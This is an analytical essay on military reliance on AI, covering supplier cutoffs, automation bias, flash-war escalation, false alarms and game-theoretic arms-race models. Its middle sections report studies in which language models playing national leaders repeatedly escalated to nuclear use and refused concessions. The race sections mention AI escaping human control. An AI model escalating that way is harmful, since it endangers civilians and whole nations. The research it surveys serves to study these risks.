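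People are supposed to catch such errors, but they tend to trust a machine that is usually right. The Patriot batteries that hit friendly aircraft in 2003, killing three aircrew, were running mostly in automatic mode, and their crews had learned to trust them unconditionally. More recently, an Israeli system called Lavender flagged about 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. +972 Magazine reported that officers put its error rate at 10 percent, but that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person. The Israeli military disputes parts of this account.

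Schneider fears that inexperienced users will either trust all of an AI's output or, once it has misled them, trust none of it. An enemy could exploit the second reaction too, by planting a few errors. If those errors persuaded commanders to stop using their AI, a force that depended on it would be about as badly off as if the enemy had shut the AI down.

Evidence that people are losing the skills to work without AI is weaker. *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (Military Times, 2026) reports that when the Pentagon ordered staff to stop using Claude, some went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. They still had a fallback, though a slower one. But Claude had been in government use for only about two years, and most of them had presumably learned to do the work before it arrived. Their successors may not have. One official told Vincent that staff must run every piece of work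 through AI at least once before bringing it in. This forces them to learn to use AI but gives them less practice at working without it.

### Suppliers who can change the service

Few states build all the AI they use. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) points out that even the United States mostly rents it. Taxpayers funded the development of Maven, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military.

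In late February 2026, after a dispute over Anthropic's limits on the use of its models, Hegseth gave his department six months to stop using them. The war with Iran began the next day. One contractor said that certifying a replacement for military networks could take 12 to 18 months. Michael said in September that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models, and that all the work on Maven had moved months earlier. But several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in operations against Iran a week before the department announced, in October, that it had stopped, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

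The removal therefore took more than seven months, even though the customer chose to leave and kept the service while it looked for a replacement. A supplier that withdrew suddenly could do far more harm. In *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, June 2026), President Trump ordered the national security agencies to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or alter an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

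A government can enforce such a contract against a company on its own soil. It has much less power over a foreign supplier, and none over that supplier's government. The clearest recent examples come from Ukraine and involve satellite links, not AI. *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) describes how, since the spring of 2026, Ukrainian drones have used links from the American company SpaceX to hit moving targets dozens or even hundreds of kilometres behind the front. On 14 October, during a dispute between Trump and President Zelensky, the drones began losing their connections at speeds above 160 kilometres per hour. The next day the limit fell to between 60 and 80, and a day later it rose again. *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (Meduza, 2026) reports that several operations failed, and cites Western media whose sources blamed the Trump administration. *Starlink helped Ukraine pull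 off Operation Vivaldi* (Axe, 2026) adds that the affected drones were helping to hold 277 square kilometres that Ukraine had just retaken.

Russia had suffered from the same dependence in February. Its troops used smuggled Starlink terminals to coordinate units and steer drones until Ukraine and SpaceX blocked every terminal not on an approved list. Ukraine then retook 201 square kilometres in five days, its fastest advance in two and a half years. According to declassified US military intelligence cited in Antena 3's *Ucraina a recuperat 400 de kilometri pătrați de teritoriu de la ruși*, the cut-off severely damaged Russian command and control. But Russia was not defeated, and blue News' *Musk and Ukraine cut off the Russians' network* describes the weakness as temporary and says the Russian offensive continued. The Insider's *No connection* predicted that the army would fall back on cables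 and old-fashioned telephone lines.

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers could restrict it in much the same way. A state can avoid this by running a copy on its own computers. If the state controls the system, the supplier can't switch that copy off remotely. The state would then need its own staff and hardware to maintain the model, which a small state may find hard to afford.

### Safeguards and what they cost

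Schneider mainly recommends remaining an enabled force, which means buying equipment that also works manually, training people to use it that way and planning campaigns that can continue if the network fails. Schneider and Macdonald call the aim graceful degradation, in which a force loses effectiveness gradually instead of failing all at once. They propose paper backups for some tasks, and networks that can split into smaller ones with their own data and processing. Such networks cost more to build and can be less efficient. Old equipment is expensive to keep, and practising without AI leaves less time to practise with it.

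Fallback drills, in which units practice working without AI, could trigger Hegseth's funding reviews for exercises that lack AI. The rule still allows them, since a commander could start an exercise with AI and switch it off halfway through. This would probably be better practice than training without AI from the start, because units in a war would lose their systems in the middle of a task.

The Pentagon has moved fastest on finding more suppliers. On 1 May 2026 it increased the number of companies authorised to supply frontier models on its most secret networks from one to eight. In his January strategy, published by the Department of War, Hegseth also tells programme managers to buy systems whose parts another company can replace without the main contractor's help. Federal News Network's commentary *The Pentagon is rewriting how it buys AI* (2026) accepts that several suppliers are harder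 to integrate but argues that using them is better than depending on one closed system.

Having eight suppliers protects against the loss of any one of them. It protects less well against shared errors, because companies may train their models on similar data, and an enemy's decoy might fool several at once. It also offers little protection if all the models reach the user through one platform, as they do in Maven. Kane and Chaudhry add that the Pentagon has not expanded its testing capacity to match.

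The political scientist Jon Lindsay is sceptical that information technology decides wars. Grossman, in *Book Review*, quotes his view that the technology becomes ever more essential without providing "any lasting decisive advantage on the battlefield". Lindsay calls relying on it a Faustian bargain, because technologies meant to reduce uncertainty become new sources of uncertainty.

If he is right, the limit on *p* in the example could fall or rise. Dependence may add less than its supporters expect. If the dependent force is worth only 90 when intact, dependence is worthwhile only while *p* is below 10/45, or 22 percent. But losing the technology may also matter less. If the disabled force is worth 50 instead of 30, the limit rises to 20/35, or 57 percent. Russia's experience in February fits both possibilities, because losing Starlink quickly led to losses of territory but did not stop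 it from fighting. A rival that understood this would have less reason to strike first.

### Can competing states afford safeguards?

In the example, an enabled force gives up 20 points of fighting value when nothing goes wrong. Whether a state can accept this depends on how close its rival is in strength. Suppose the rival's force is worth 90 and has a 50 percent chance of disabling the state's systems. The enabled force is worth more on average, 72.5 compared with 65, but it never outmatches the rival, while the dependent force does so half the time. A government that cares only about winning might therefore choose dependence even though the risk is well above the 36 percent break-even point. If the rival's force is worth only 50, the enabled force outmatches it every time, so the state has no reason to gamble on dependence.

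States in a close competition are the most likely to skimp on safeguards. If both sides kept a fallback for operating without AI, neither would fall behind by doing so, which makes such fallbacks a natural subject for an agreement. However, each side would find it hard to check whether the other's crews can work without their software.

American policy since 2025 suggests that competition leaves room for some safeguards but not others. Adding suppliers makes the military safer and also speeds up its access to newer models. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Military Times, 2026) reports that after the break with Anthropic, the Marine Corps pushed to bring forward a small company's planning software by more than a year. But independent testing has declined. Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office roughly in half in May 2025, and the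 office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list.

Trump's June order calls for rigorous testing and standard methods, but Kane and Chaudhry note that it provides no money for the work and puts no office in charge of assurance. They also argue that testing need not slow adoption, because commanders are more willing to use a system that has passed a test they trust. This argument seems right for software that people can choose to ignore, but it would not help much where commanders have to use a new model before anyone has had time to test it.

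### Which harms need an enemy?

Some of these failures would happen without any enemy action. The Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft, and a shared model can make the same mistake everywhere even if nobody has tampered with it. Such errors are private harms when they hurt only the state that adopted the system. A state can reduce them without an agreement with its rival by testing its systems, keeping manual skills in practice and using more than one model, although the rivalry may make it reluctant to take the time. It can also protect itself against the loss of a domestic supplier. A small state that depends on a foreign supplier has fewer options, because it may have nobody else to buy from.

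Deliberate tampering and network attacks, by contrast, happen only because someone wants to exploit the dependence. An enemy can also make an ordinary failure much more harmful. In peacetime a day without communications is mostly an inconvenience, but Ukraine used the Russian blackout to take ground. A fallback helps here too, because it leaves an attacker with less to gain.

Of the harms caused by dependence on AI, first-strike pressure is the hardest for a state to remove alone. A state can keep its own forces from becoming dependent, but it cannot make its rival do the same, and a dependent rival may strike first because it fears an attack on its own systems.

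## How does one state's adoption endanger other states?

First-strike pressure is a shared harm, meaning that one state's adoption harms other states as well. An agreement between rivals would mainly have to reduce shared harms, because a state can deal with most private harms on its own. Researchers worry about three other shared harms: competition over speed could push people out of decisions, automated forces could react to each other faster than anyone can intervene, and a state could mistake a machine's accident for an attack.

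### Faster but worse

As US deputy secretary of defense, Robert Work asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that made decisions faster than humans, even if the decisions were bad. CNAS uses his question to describe an "arms race in speed", in which commanders hand decisions to machines they do not fully trust because their rivals have done so.

Suppose a human crew takes ten minutes over each decision to fire and gets 90 percent of them right, while a machine takes one minute and gets 60 percent right. In ten minutes, the machine gets six of ten decisions right, while the crew makes only one decision. In a battle between drone swarms, the side with the machine would probably win despite its four mistakes, so the other side would have reason to automate too. Speed is worth much less when a single mistake could start a war. The harm from mistakes is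 also shared, because they may kill civilians or citizens of a country outside the war and draw their governments in.

The same competition discourages testing. If a state fields an untested system because it expects its rival to do so, the rival has a reason to field one too. CNAS expects this pressure to be greatest just before and during wars, and suggests it may have hastened the introduction of poison gas in the First World War.

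The speed of conventional war could also affect how states control their nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz describes how leaders who feared losing a fast war before they had time to think might adopt launch on warning, firing when sensors report an attack instead of waiting for it to land. They might also authorise local commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons.

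There is good evidence that governments feel this pressure, including Hegseth's "speed wins" memorandum, but much less that it has removed people from decisions. Air-defence systems have automatic modes, but militaries would need these even if people launched every incoming missile. Scharre told Rodriguez that senior American officers still want a human in the loop, although this is not official policy. He expects a general shift to machine-speed warfare to take decades. He finds the idea of a speed limit on warfare appealing but does not know how it would work in practice.

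### Flash war

Even machines that work as designed could cause a war that nobody wanted. Scharre compares this risk to stock markets, where algorithms trade within milliseconds and have sometimes caused sudden "flash crashes". Exchanges introduced circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too sharply, but nobody has the authority to halt a war.

A simple model shows how automated military systems could escalate a conflict. Suppose state A's system answers any hostile act with *a* times as much force, and state B's system answers with *b* times as much. Each pair of responses multiplies the force by *ab*. If both numbers are 1.5, the tenth response is about 58 times as strong as the original incident, and machines could reach that level in seconds. People can escalate in the same way, but they usually have time to notice what is happening. If A sets its system to answer with only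 0.6 times the force, *ab* falls to 0.9 and the exchange dies down.

Real systems would follow more complicated rules, and commanders cannot foresee every situation where those rules will apply. CNAS points out that a human officer in disputed waters can act sensibly on an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". In 2021 it judged that even the most advanced AI could not understand such guidance. Language models have since become much better at interpreting vague instructions, so this objection is weaker now. But a commander still needs to know how the system will act on those instructions.

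A wargame in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) is the closest thing to a test of this danger. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. The researchers concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding an opponent's signals, especially signals that the opponent wants to de-escalate. But this was one exploratory game, and AI has changed a great deal since.

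RAND's players also signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments suggesting that nuclear threats may be more credible when automated systems back them, because people then have less control over the outcome. A state might therefore automate partly to frighten its rival.

### Accidents that look like attacks

The best-documented danger, a false alarm from a warning system, is older than modern AI. Petrov received a false alarm just after midnight on 26 September 1983, according to the World Economic Forum (2018). He told his superiors that the warning system, Oko, had malfunctioned.

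He also had good statistical grounds for doubt. Suppose that a warning system never misses a real attack and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, false alarms are 100 times as common as attacks, and an alarm has only about a 1 percent chance of being genuine. Unlike a machine that launched on every alarm, an officer can consider how rarely alarms are genuine, along with odd details such as the small number of missiles.

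The Soviet Union came closer to such a machine with a system called Perimeter. Horowitz notes that experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders.

Modern AI in a warning system might miss a real attack or raise a false alarm. Engineers would have to train it on simulated attacks, and an enemy might deceive it. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that because wars are rare, a model trained on past crises would tend to treat unusual activity as routine. But designers would probably adjust the system to avoid missing an attack, which would produce more false alarms.

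The Soviet VRYAN system shows that a machine can be dangerous even if it only gives advice. The KGB and East Germany's Stasi worked together on detecting a Western first strike from 1981 to 1989, according to the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War*. A 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board describes VRYAN as a computer program for measuring the balance of power, meant to warn when the Soviet Union had become so weak that it might need to attack first. The model had more than 40,000 weighted elements and the Soviets were "highly dependent" on it, according to the report as quoted in Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*.

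Much of VRYAN's data was bogus, but a CIA study (1997) concluded that Soviet fears of an attack were probably genuine. A faulty model may therefore have raised the risk of war for the United States, which could not correct the model.

AI could also make an officer in Petrov's position less likely to doubt the machine. Horowitz cites experiments in which people monitoring a task with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people with no aid. Training may help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that a sample from the US Military Academy was less prone than the general public to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. But participants in an experiment know that no missiles are coming, so the results may not hold in a real alert.

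### Language models in simulated crises

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but language models could still shape the advice those humans receive, as VRYAN did. Researchers have therefore had models play leaders or their advisers. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which models chose among 27 actions over a simulated 14-day crisis. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all of the models escalated at first, and most, on rare occasions, suddenly chose violent or nuclear escalation.

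Payne had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent, and no model ever made even a small concession. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal, as GPT-5.2 crossed the nuclear threshold in 17 percent of its open-ended games but in every game with a time limit.

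Payne's games also included accidents, in which the software replaced a player's action with a more violent one and only that player knew it was unintended. These happened occasionally. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had already chosen an extreme action, and an accident escalated it to all-out war.

The newest and largest test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), had less alarming results. It put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model, but they used them in under 2 percent.

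Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so a model with an independent 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 28 percent of games. The studies' designs probably explain much of the rest, since Payne's players had an opponent to beat and could lose outright, while Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation.

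The answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 percent of cases. The models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States, though some of this difference may reflect the countries' real doctrines. Touchent found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English (*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, 2026).

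It is not clear that people would do better. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, a fictional crisis near Taiwan and had OpenAI models simulate similar teams. Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, but GPT-4 matched them on only 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and they played much the same whether the researchers described the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths.

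*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with MBA students. The closest model made the same choice as the students 54 percent of the time in the first round, and no model matched them more than 33 percent of the time in the second. Both the models and the students chose harsher actions as the crises went on.

### Models in conflict games

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models play a repeated game in which each player could attack or do nothing. The payoffs were those of a prisoner's dilemma, which theorists use to study conflict. Two-player games ended in war 65 percent of the time. With three players the figure rose to 81 percent, and if the players knew in advance how long the game would last, every game ended in war. The rate of war fell to 42.5 percent when players could exchange messages. The game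 was harsher than most rivalries because any attack ended it, so nobody could retaliate.

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 scenarios that GPT-5.1 wrote from a catalogue of AI risks. Each scenario had the structure of a standard game, and the same model played both sides. The models reached the best joint outcome in 47 percent of prisoner's dilemmas, 57 percent of stag hunts, and 77 percent of games of chicken, in which mutual defection is the worst result for both players.

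Individual models differed widely from these averages. One of the prisoner's dilemmas was about whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. Across all the prisoner's dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 98 percent and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 2 percent. The advice a state gets could therefore depend as much on its choice of supplier as on the situation. Presentation also mattered, and the models defected in about 91 percent of prisoner's dilemmas when the researchers removed the story and showed only the payoffs.

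Recommendations from a trusted mediator raised the share of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points across all the games. Messages between players helped overall, but in the game of chicken they raised the rate of mutual crashes from 6 to 26 percent. Models often did not give way when they predicted that the other player would.

None of these experiments predicts what a state would do. Chupilkin warns against generalising from models to states, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. Real leaders can ignore a model, ask for other options or wait, and they would suffer the consequences of a nuclear war. The experiments are better evidence about the advice leaders might receive. That advice can change with the model, the wording, the language or a deadline, so a model that seems restrained in one test may be aggressive in another. A government can test its own models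 under many conditions, but not its rival's.

### Could AI make crises safer?

AI may also make surprise attacks harder. Scharre points out that American intelligence and satellite images revealed Russia's preparations to invade Ukraine, which let Washington warn its allies. Drones also expose assaults in advance along the static front in Ukraine. These examples suggest that surveillance reduces what an attacker can gain from surprise. They don't show that it prevents war, since Russia invaded anyway and kept fighting.

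Better surveillance could also threaten a state's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If AI helped a rival track its mobile missile launchers and submarines, the state might feel pressure to fire first. Horowitz doubts that such targeting will be practical soon, because an attacker would have to find the launchers across a large country and hit them before they moved. But a nervous government might fire first without knowing whether its rival could do this.

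Horowitz also argues that militaries have strong reasons to be careful, because they want weapons that work and their leaders want to control nuclear escalation themselves. Faster detection of a launch could even give leaders more time to think. He expects states that are confident in their second strike to take the fewest risks with AI, while vulnerable ones such as North Korea or Pakistan may find automation more tempting. This is reassuring about the United States, but one insecure state is enough to endanger the others. Horowitz says there is not yet enough evidence to settle the question.

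In 2023, CSIS asked 29 people with at least ten years of national security experience to respond to a crisis between two fictional nuclear powers. It randomly assigned them to two groups, only one of which knew how much AI the rival had. The groups did not differ significantly in their initial crisis strategy or in the nuclear risk they perceived. Players focused on the intentions of human leaders and looked for ways to communicate with them, which CSIS takes as a sign that human judgement will remain central.

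With only 29 players, the games could easily have missed a real difference. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so comparing them could not show how AI itself affects a crisis. The rival's moves were scripted and the players were human, so machines could not escalate against each other. The one significant difference between the groups was that players who did not know the extent of the rival's AI responded more forcefully to a large conventional attack. Uncertainty about a rival's adoption may therefore be dangerous even if the AI works well.

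### What one state's restraint can achieve

The danger of accidents has the strongest evidence, because the 1983 false alarm happened. One state can reduce this danger without waiting for the other. If each of two rivals has a 1 percent chance per year of starting a war through a false alarm, the combined risk is about 2 percent per year. A state that keeps a competent person between the alarm and the launch might remove most of its own 1 percent, which would make both states safer, but the other 1 percent depends entirely on its rival.

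The evidence for flash war is much thinner, mainly a market analogy and a single RAND game. Restraint by one state could do more here, because escalation continues only if both sides keep responding. In the earlier model, A could stop the spiral alone by answering each attack with 0.6 times its force, but A would absorb heavier blows than it returned. If B answered with twice the force, A would have to answer with less than half. If both agreed to answer with about 0.95 times the force, the exchange would fade just as quickly as when A alone used 0.6, and neither would bear most of the damage.

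The evidence for danger from competition in speed is moderate compared with the other dangers, because the pressure to act faster is easy to observe but the removal of humans from decisions is still mostly a forecast. One state can also do less about this danger than about the others. A state that slows down alone may ease its rival's fears a little, but it gives the rival an advantage in any fight where speed decides the outcome, so neither can slow down safely unless both do.

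## Is the choice between speed and restraint a prisoner's dilemma?

If two rivals can slow down safely only when both do, they need some kind of agreement. How strong it must be depends on what each state would do if it were certain that the other would comply. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would still break the limit, so the agreement needs enforcement. In a stag hunt, each would comply, so the agreement only needs to assure each state that the other will too.

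Writers on AI often assume which of the two games applies. Cobben and colleagues, for instance, treat capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. In their scenario about autonomous weapons, a defence minister's best outcome is to speed up while the rival holds back, which brings deterrence and prestige. That ranking makes the scenario a prisoner's dilemma. A minister who cared less about prestige and more about losing control of the weapons could be in a stag hunt, even with the same rival and draft treaty.

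### A race with one winner

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, derive the ranking from a few quantities. Their RAND report is about development, not adoption. Two countries race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most or all work of economic or military value, and exactly one of them gets there first. Each chooses its pace once, without knowing the other's choice. It can restrain itself or accelerate, which means putting less effort into reducing risk. The model has four quantities:

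- **A** is the winner's payoff.
- **B** is the loser's payoff, which is still positive because the loser can use the technology later.
- **x** is the chance that a country wins if it restrains itself while the other accelerates. It is below one half. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance.
- **c** is a cost that both countries pay if either accelerates. It stands for disasters such as losing control of the AI, its misuse to make weapons, or a war between great powers.

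The table gives one country's expected payoffs, first as formulas and then with the illustrative values A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3.

| | Expected payoff | If c = 1 | If c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | (A + B)/2 | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerate alone | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Restrain itself alone | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Both accelerate | (A + B)/2 − c | 5 | 3 |

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, an increase of 0.5 − x. Winning instead of losing is worth A − B, so the increase is worth

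g = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

which here is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. This g is again the value of being ahead, as in the earlier formula for the value of adoption, but it is now a single number. A country that holds back alone loses the same amount.

If the rival restrains itself, accelerating gains the country g but brings on the loss c, so it is worthwhile only if g is greater than c. If the rival accelerates, the country suffers c whatever it does but gains g only by accelerating, so accelerating is always the better choice.

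The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when g exceeds c. With c = 1, a country gets 6.6 by accelerating against a restrained rival and only 6 by holding back. When c exceeds g, the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. With c = 3, a country gets 4.6 by accelerating against a restrained rival and 6 by holding back, so neither country wants to break the limit first. But mutual acceleration is also an equilibrium, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate gets 3 by doing the same and 1.4 by holding back.

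A large danger does not guarantee a stag hunt. If acceleration made victory almost certain, say with x = 0.1, g would rise to 3.2 and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma even with c = 3. Anything that narrows the gap between winning and losing, such as a promise to share the benefits, lowers g and makes a prisoner's dilemma less likely.

The model also assumes that both countries see the game the same way, and a limit can fail if they don't. Suppose c is 3, but one country values winning at 20 more than losing, rather than 8. Its g is then 4, which is more than c, so it accelerates whatever the other does. The other country would have kept to a mutual limit, but now it has to accelerate too. Disagreement about c has the same effect. When Hegseth writes that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than imperfect alignment, he is in effect claiming that g exceeds the harm. If the United States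 acts on that belief, China has a reason to accelerate even if it thinks the harm is much larger.

### The case for a stag hunt

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 forum post by someone who teaches philosophy, argues that the race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, is probably a stag hunt. In the post's model, if neither side builds it, nothing changes and both get 0. If one side wins the race and keeps control of its AI, it gains W and the other side loses W. With probability *q*, the winner loses control and both sides suffer a catastrophe of size D.

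A side that builds alone can therefore expect (1 − *q*)W − *q*D, which is better than 0 only if *q* is below W/(W + D). The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a stag hunt above it. If the catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent.

The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who wrote that an agreement could not work unless the chance of catastrophe were "well north of 50%". In this model, a threshold of 50 percent is correct only if the catastrophe is no worse than losing the race to a rival. If human extinction is 99 times as bad as losing, the threshold falls to 1 percent. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more. According to the post, their estimates imply that cooperation with China should be possible in principle.

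In the post's model, the crossover doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race. A side that is certain of its rival's restraint has no race to lose, so the fear of losing matters only when it doubts the rival. In RAND's model, the crossover does depend on the fear of losing, because the race continues at a slower pace even if both sides hold back, and one side still loses. If B were −6 instead of 2, g would double to 3.2, and the stag hunt with c = 3 would become a prisoner's dilemma.

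RAND's assumption fits military AI adoption better. Two states that agreed to limit autonomous weapons would still have armies and still worry about whose was stronger. The post's reassuring result about the fear of losing therefore does not apply here.

The post's comparison with nuclear weapons carries over better. Suppose it costs 1 to build a nuclear arsenal, and a state that has one can take 2 from a rival that doesn't. A state that builds alone gains 1, and if both build, each loses 1. Whatever the other does, each state does better by building, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose both have arsenals that can survive an attack, though a first strike would weaken the other side's reply. The post gives each side 0 if neither fires, −2 for striking first, −4 if both strike and −5 for being the only one that holds fire, which makes this a stag hunt. If this is roughly right, states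 may find it easier to agree on how to use a military AI system than on whether to have it.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from the racers' own premises. The usual case for a race assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. But a rival that expected this might attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat the world's armies could also destroy its owner if it escaped control, and if it didn't escape, the few people controlling it could overthrow their own government. Winning is therefore worth much less than the racers think.

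Katzke and Futerman call the result a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. (Their table matches their description only if the second player's payoff comes first in each cell.) The payoffs illustrate their conclusion but are not evidence for it. The argument depends on how likely war, loss of control and domestic tyranny are, and they take no position on the probability of losing control.

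Katzke and Futerman also limit the claim to superintelligence. They think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, partly because civilian and military systems are hard to tell apart, and they suggest separate agreements for narrower systems such as autonomous drones. Their reasoning about what the winner gains also depends on a sudden leap in capability. If AI spreads gradually through armies and economies, they expect rivals to keep up, so nobody gets the decisive advantage that makes winning so dangerous.

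### Temptation and fear

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks such agreements would collapse. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), he writes that if the race is tight, any arms-control equilibrium seems "extremely unstable". A lead of a few months could be decisive, so each side would have a strong incentive to break out of the agreement in secret and would fear that the other was about to.

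A state might break an agreed limit because it wants an advantage or because it fears that its rival will break the limit first. If it would do so even when it knew the rival was complying, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it would do so only because it suspected the rival, the game may be a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma, and better information could prevent the agreement from collapsing. Katzke and Futerman address the temptation by arguing that the advantage is not worth having. Their argument is weaker against the fear, because even in a trust dilemma a state races if it doubts its rival enough.

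Aschenbrenner takes the danger of losing control seriously. He thinks a close race would leave no time for safety, so he wants the United States and its allies to have a lead of perhaps two years and says they could use part of it to make the technology safe. In RAND's terms, he thinks c depends on who wins and by how much. A government that believes this will see its own acceleration as safer than its rival's, and if the rival believes the same about itself, both will accelerate.

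To support his claim, he argues that the Cold War arms-control agreements of the 1980s were stable because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a state that cheated by building more could not escape retaliation. An agreement to have no nuclear weapons would be much less stable, since the first state to build a few could threaten everyone else. This is a good argument against banning something that would be decisive in small amounts, but it also supports limits that leave both sides well armed. A state that secretly exceeded a ceiling on autonomous drones would still face its rival's drones, aircraft and nuclear missiles.

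A lead in military adoption would probably not be decisive. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the major powers to reach AI milestones too close together for one of them to remake the international order. They add that a state with a temporary lead would hesitate to exploit it because it would not know how large the lead was or how long it would last. James Fearon argues in the same volume that even AGI would not allow a safe first strike on a well-prepared nuclear power, because the attacker could not rehearse the attack and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons. Aschenbrenner disagrees, and expects superintelligence to find submarines and disable arsenals.

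If Vaynman, Volpe and Fearon are right, the gap between A and B is smaller for adoption than the racers assume, which makes g smaller. But the harms of adopting today's military AI are probably also smaller than those of losing control of a superintelligence, so the game that states are in depends on whether g or the harms shrink more. Leaders' beliefs also matter. Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that a government may attack to prevent a technically impossible breakthrough if it thinks the breakthrough is near.

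### When a state prefers the race

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt both assume that the rivals prefer mutual restraint to a race. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, warns against assuming this. If at least one side prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation, the game is a deadlock, and no agreement can benefit both sides, however well they monitor it. Oye advises scholars to check for deadlock before asking why the parties to a conflict failed to cooperate.

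Disarmament talks in the 1950s show how easily a failure to agree can be mistaken for a prisoner's dilemma. By May 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union were close to agreement on the main terms of a treaty, but the negotiations failed. The failure looked like a prisoner's dilemma, in which two sides that wanted a deal could not trust each other. In *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, Evangelista (1990) used declassified American documents to argue that the United States did not favour an agreement at the time. He also faults theories that treat a state as a single player, because they leave out domestic pressure for arms.

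In RAND's model, mutual acceleration is best for both countries only if c is negative, meaning that racing makes everyone better off. Abraham and colleagues call this implausible for AGI. In the 2026 post, deadlock can also arise if the winner gains 10 and the loser loses only 4. An even race is then worth 3 on average, which is more than the 0 from not racing as long as the risk of catastrophe is small.

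Deadlock is quite common in military adoption. Suppose a tool gives its user a benefit of 1 whatever the rival does, and causes no harm. With the same A, B and x as before, a state gets 6 if both do without the tool and 7 if both adopt it. Conley's system for sending warnings to aircraft is probably like this, and so is most office software.

Outside observers cannot easily tell whether a government is in a deadlock or a prisoner's dilemma, since in either game it moves fast whatever its rival does. Hegseth's memorandum is consistent with both. Observers could tell which game Washington is in only if China offered a mutual limit that Washington could check. A government in a prisoner's dilemma would want the deal, though it might later be tempted to cheat, while one in a deadlock would find reasons to refuse.

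### From building AGI to adopting military AI

RAND's model needs some reinterpretation to describe adoption, because nobody wins an adoption race on a particular day. A and B can stand for how secure a state is when its military ends up ahead or behind, and x for the chance that the slower adopter ends up ahead anyway. That chance may be fairly high, because a late adopter can copy what works. If waiting and copying were better than going first, B would exceed A, g would be negative, and neither state would have any reason to hurry.

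The cost c is harder to carry over. Abraham and colleagues assume that one accelerating country causes the whole shared cost and that a second adds nothing. This assumption makes sense for a race that produces a single AGI. It also creates the stag hunt, because a country's only reason to accelerate against an accelerating rival is that the damage is already done. They list the assumption among the model's limitations but do not work out the alternatives.

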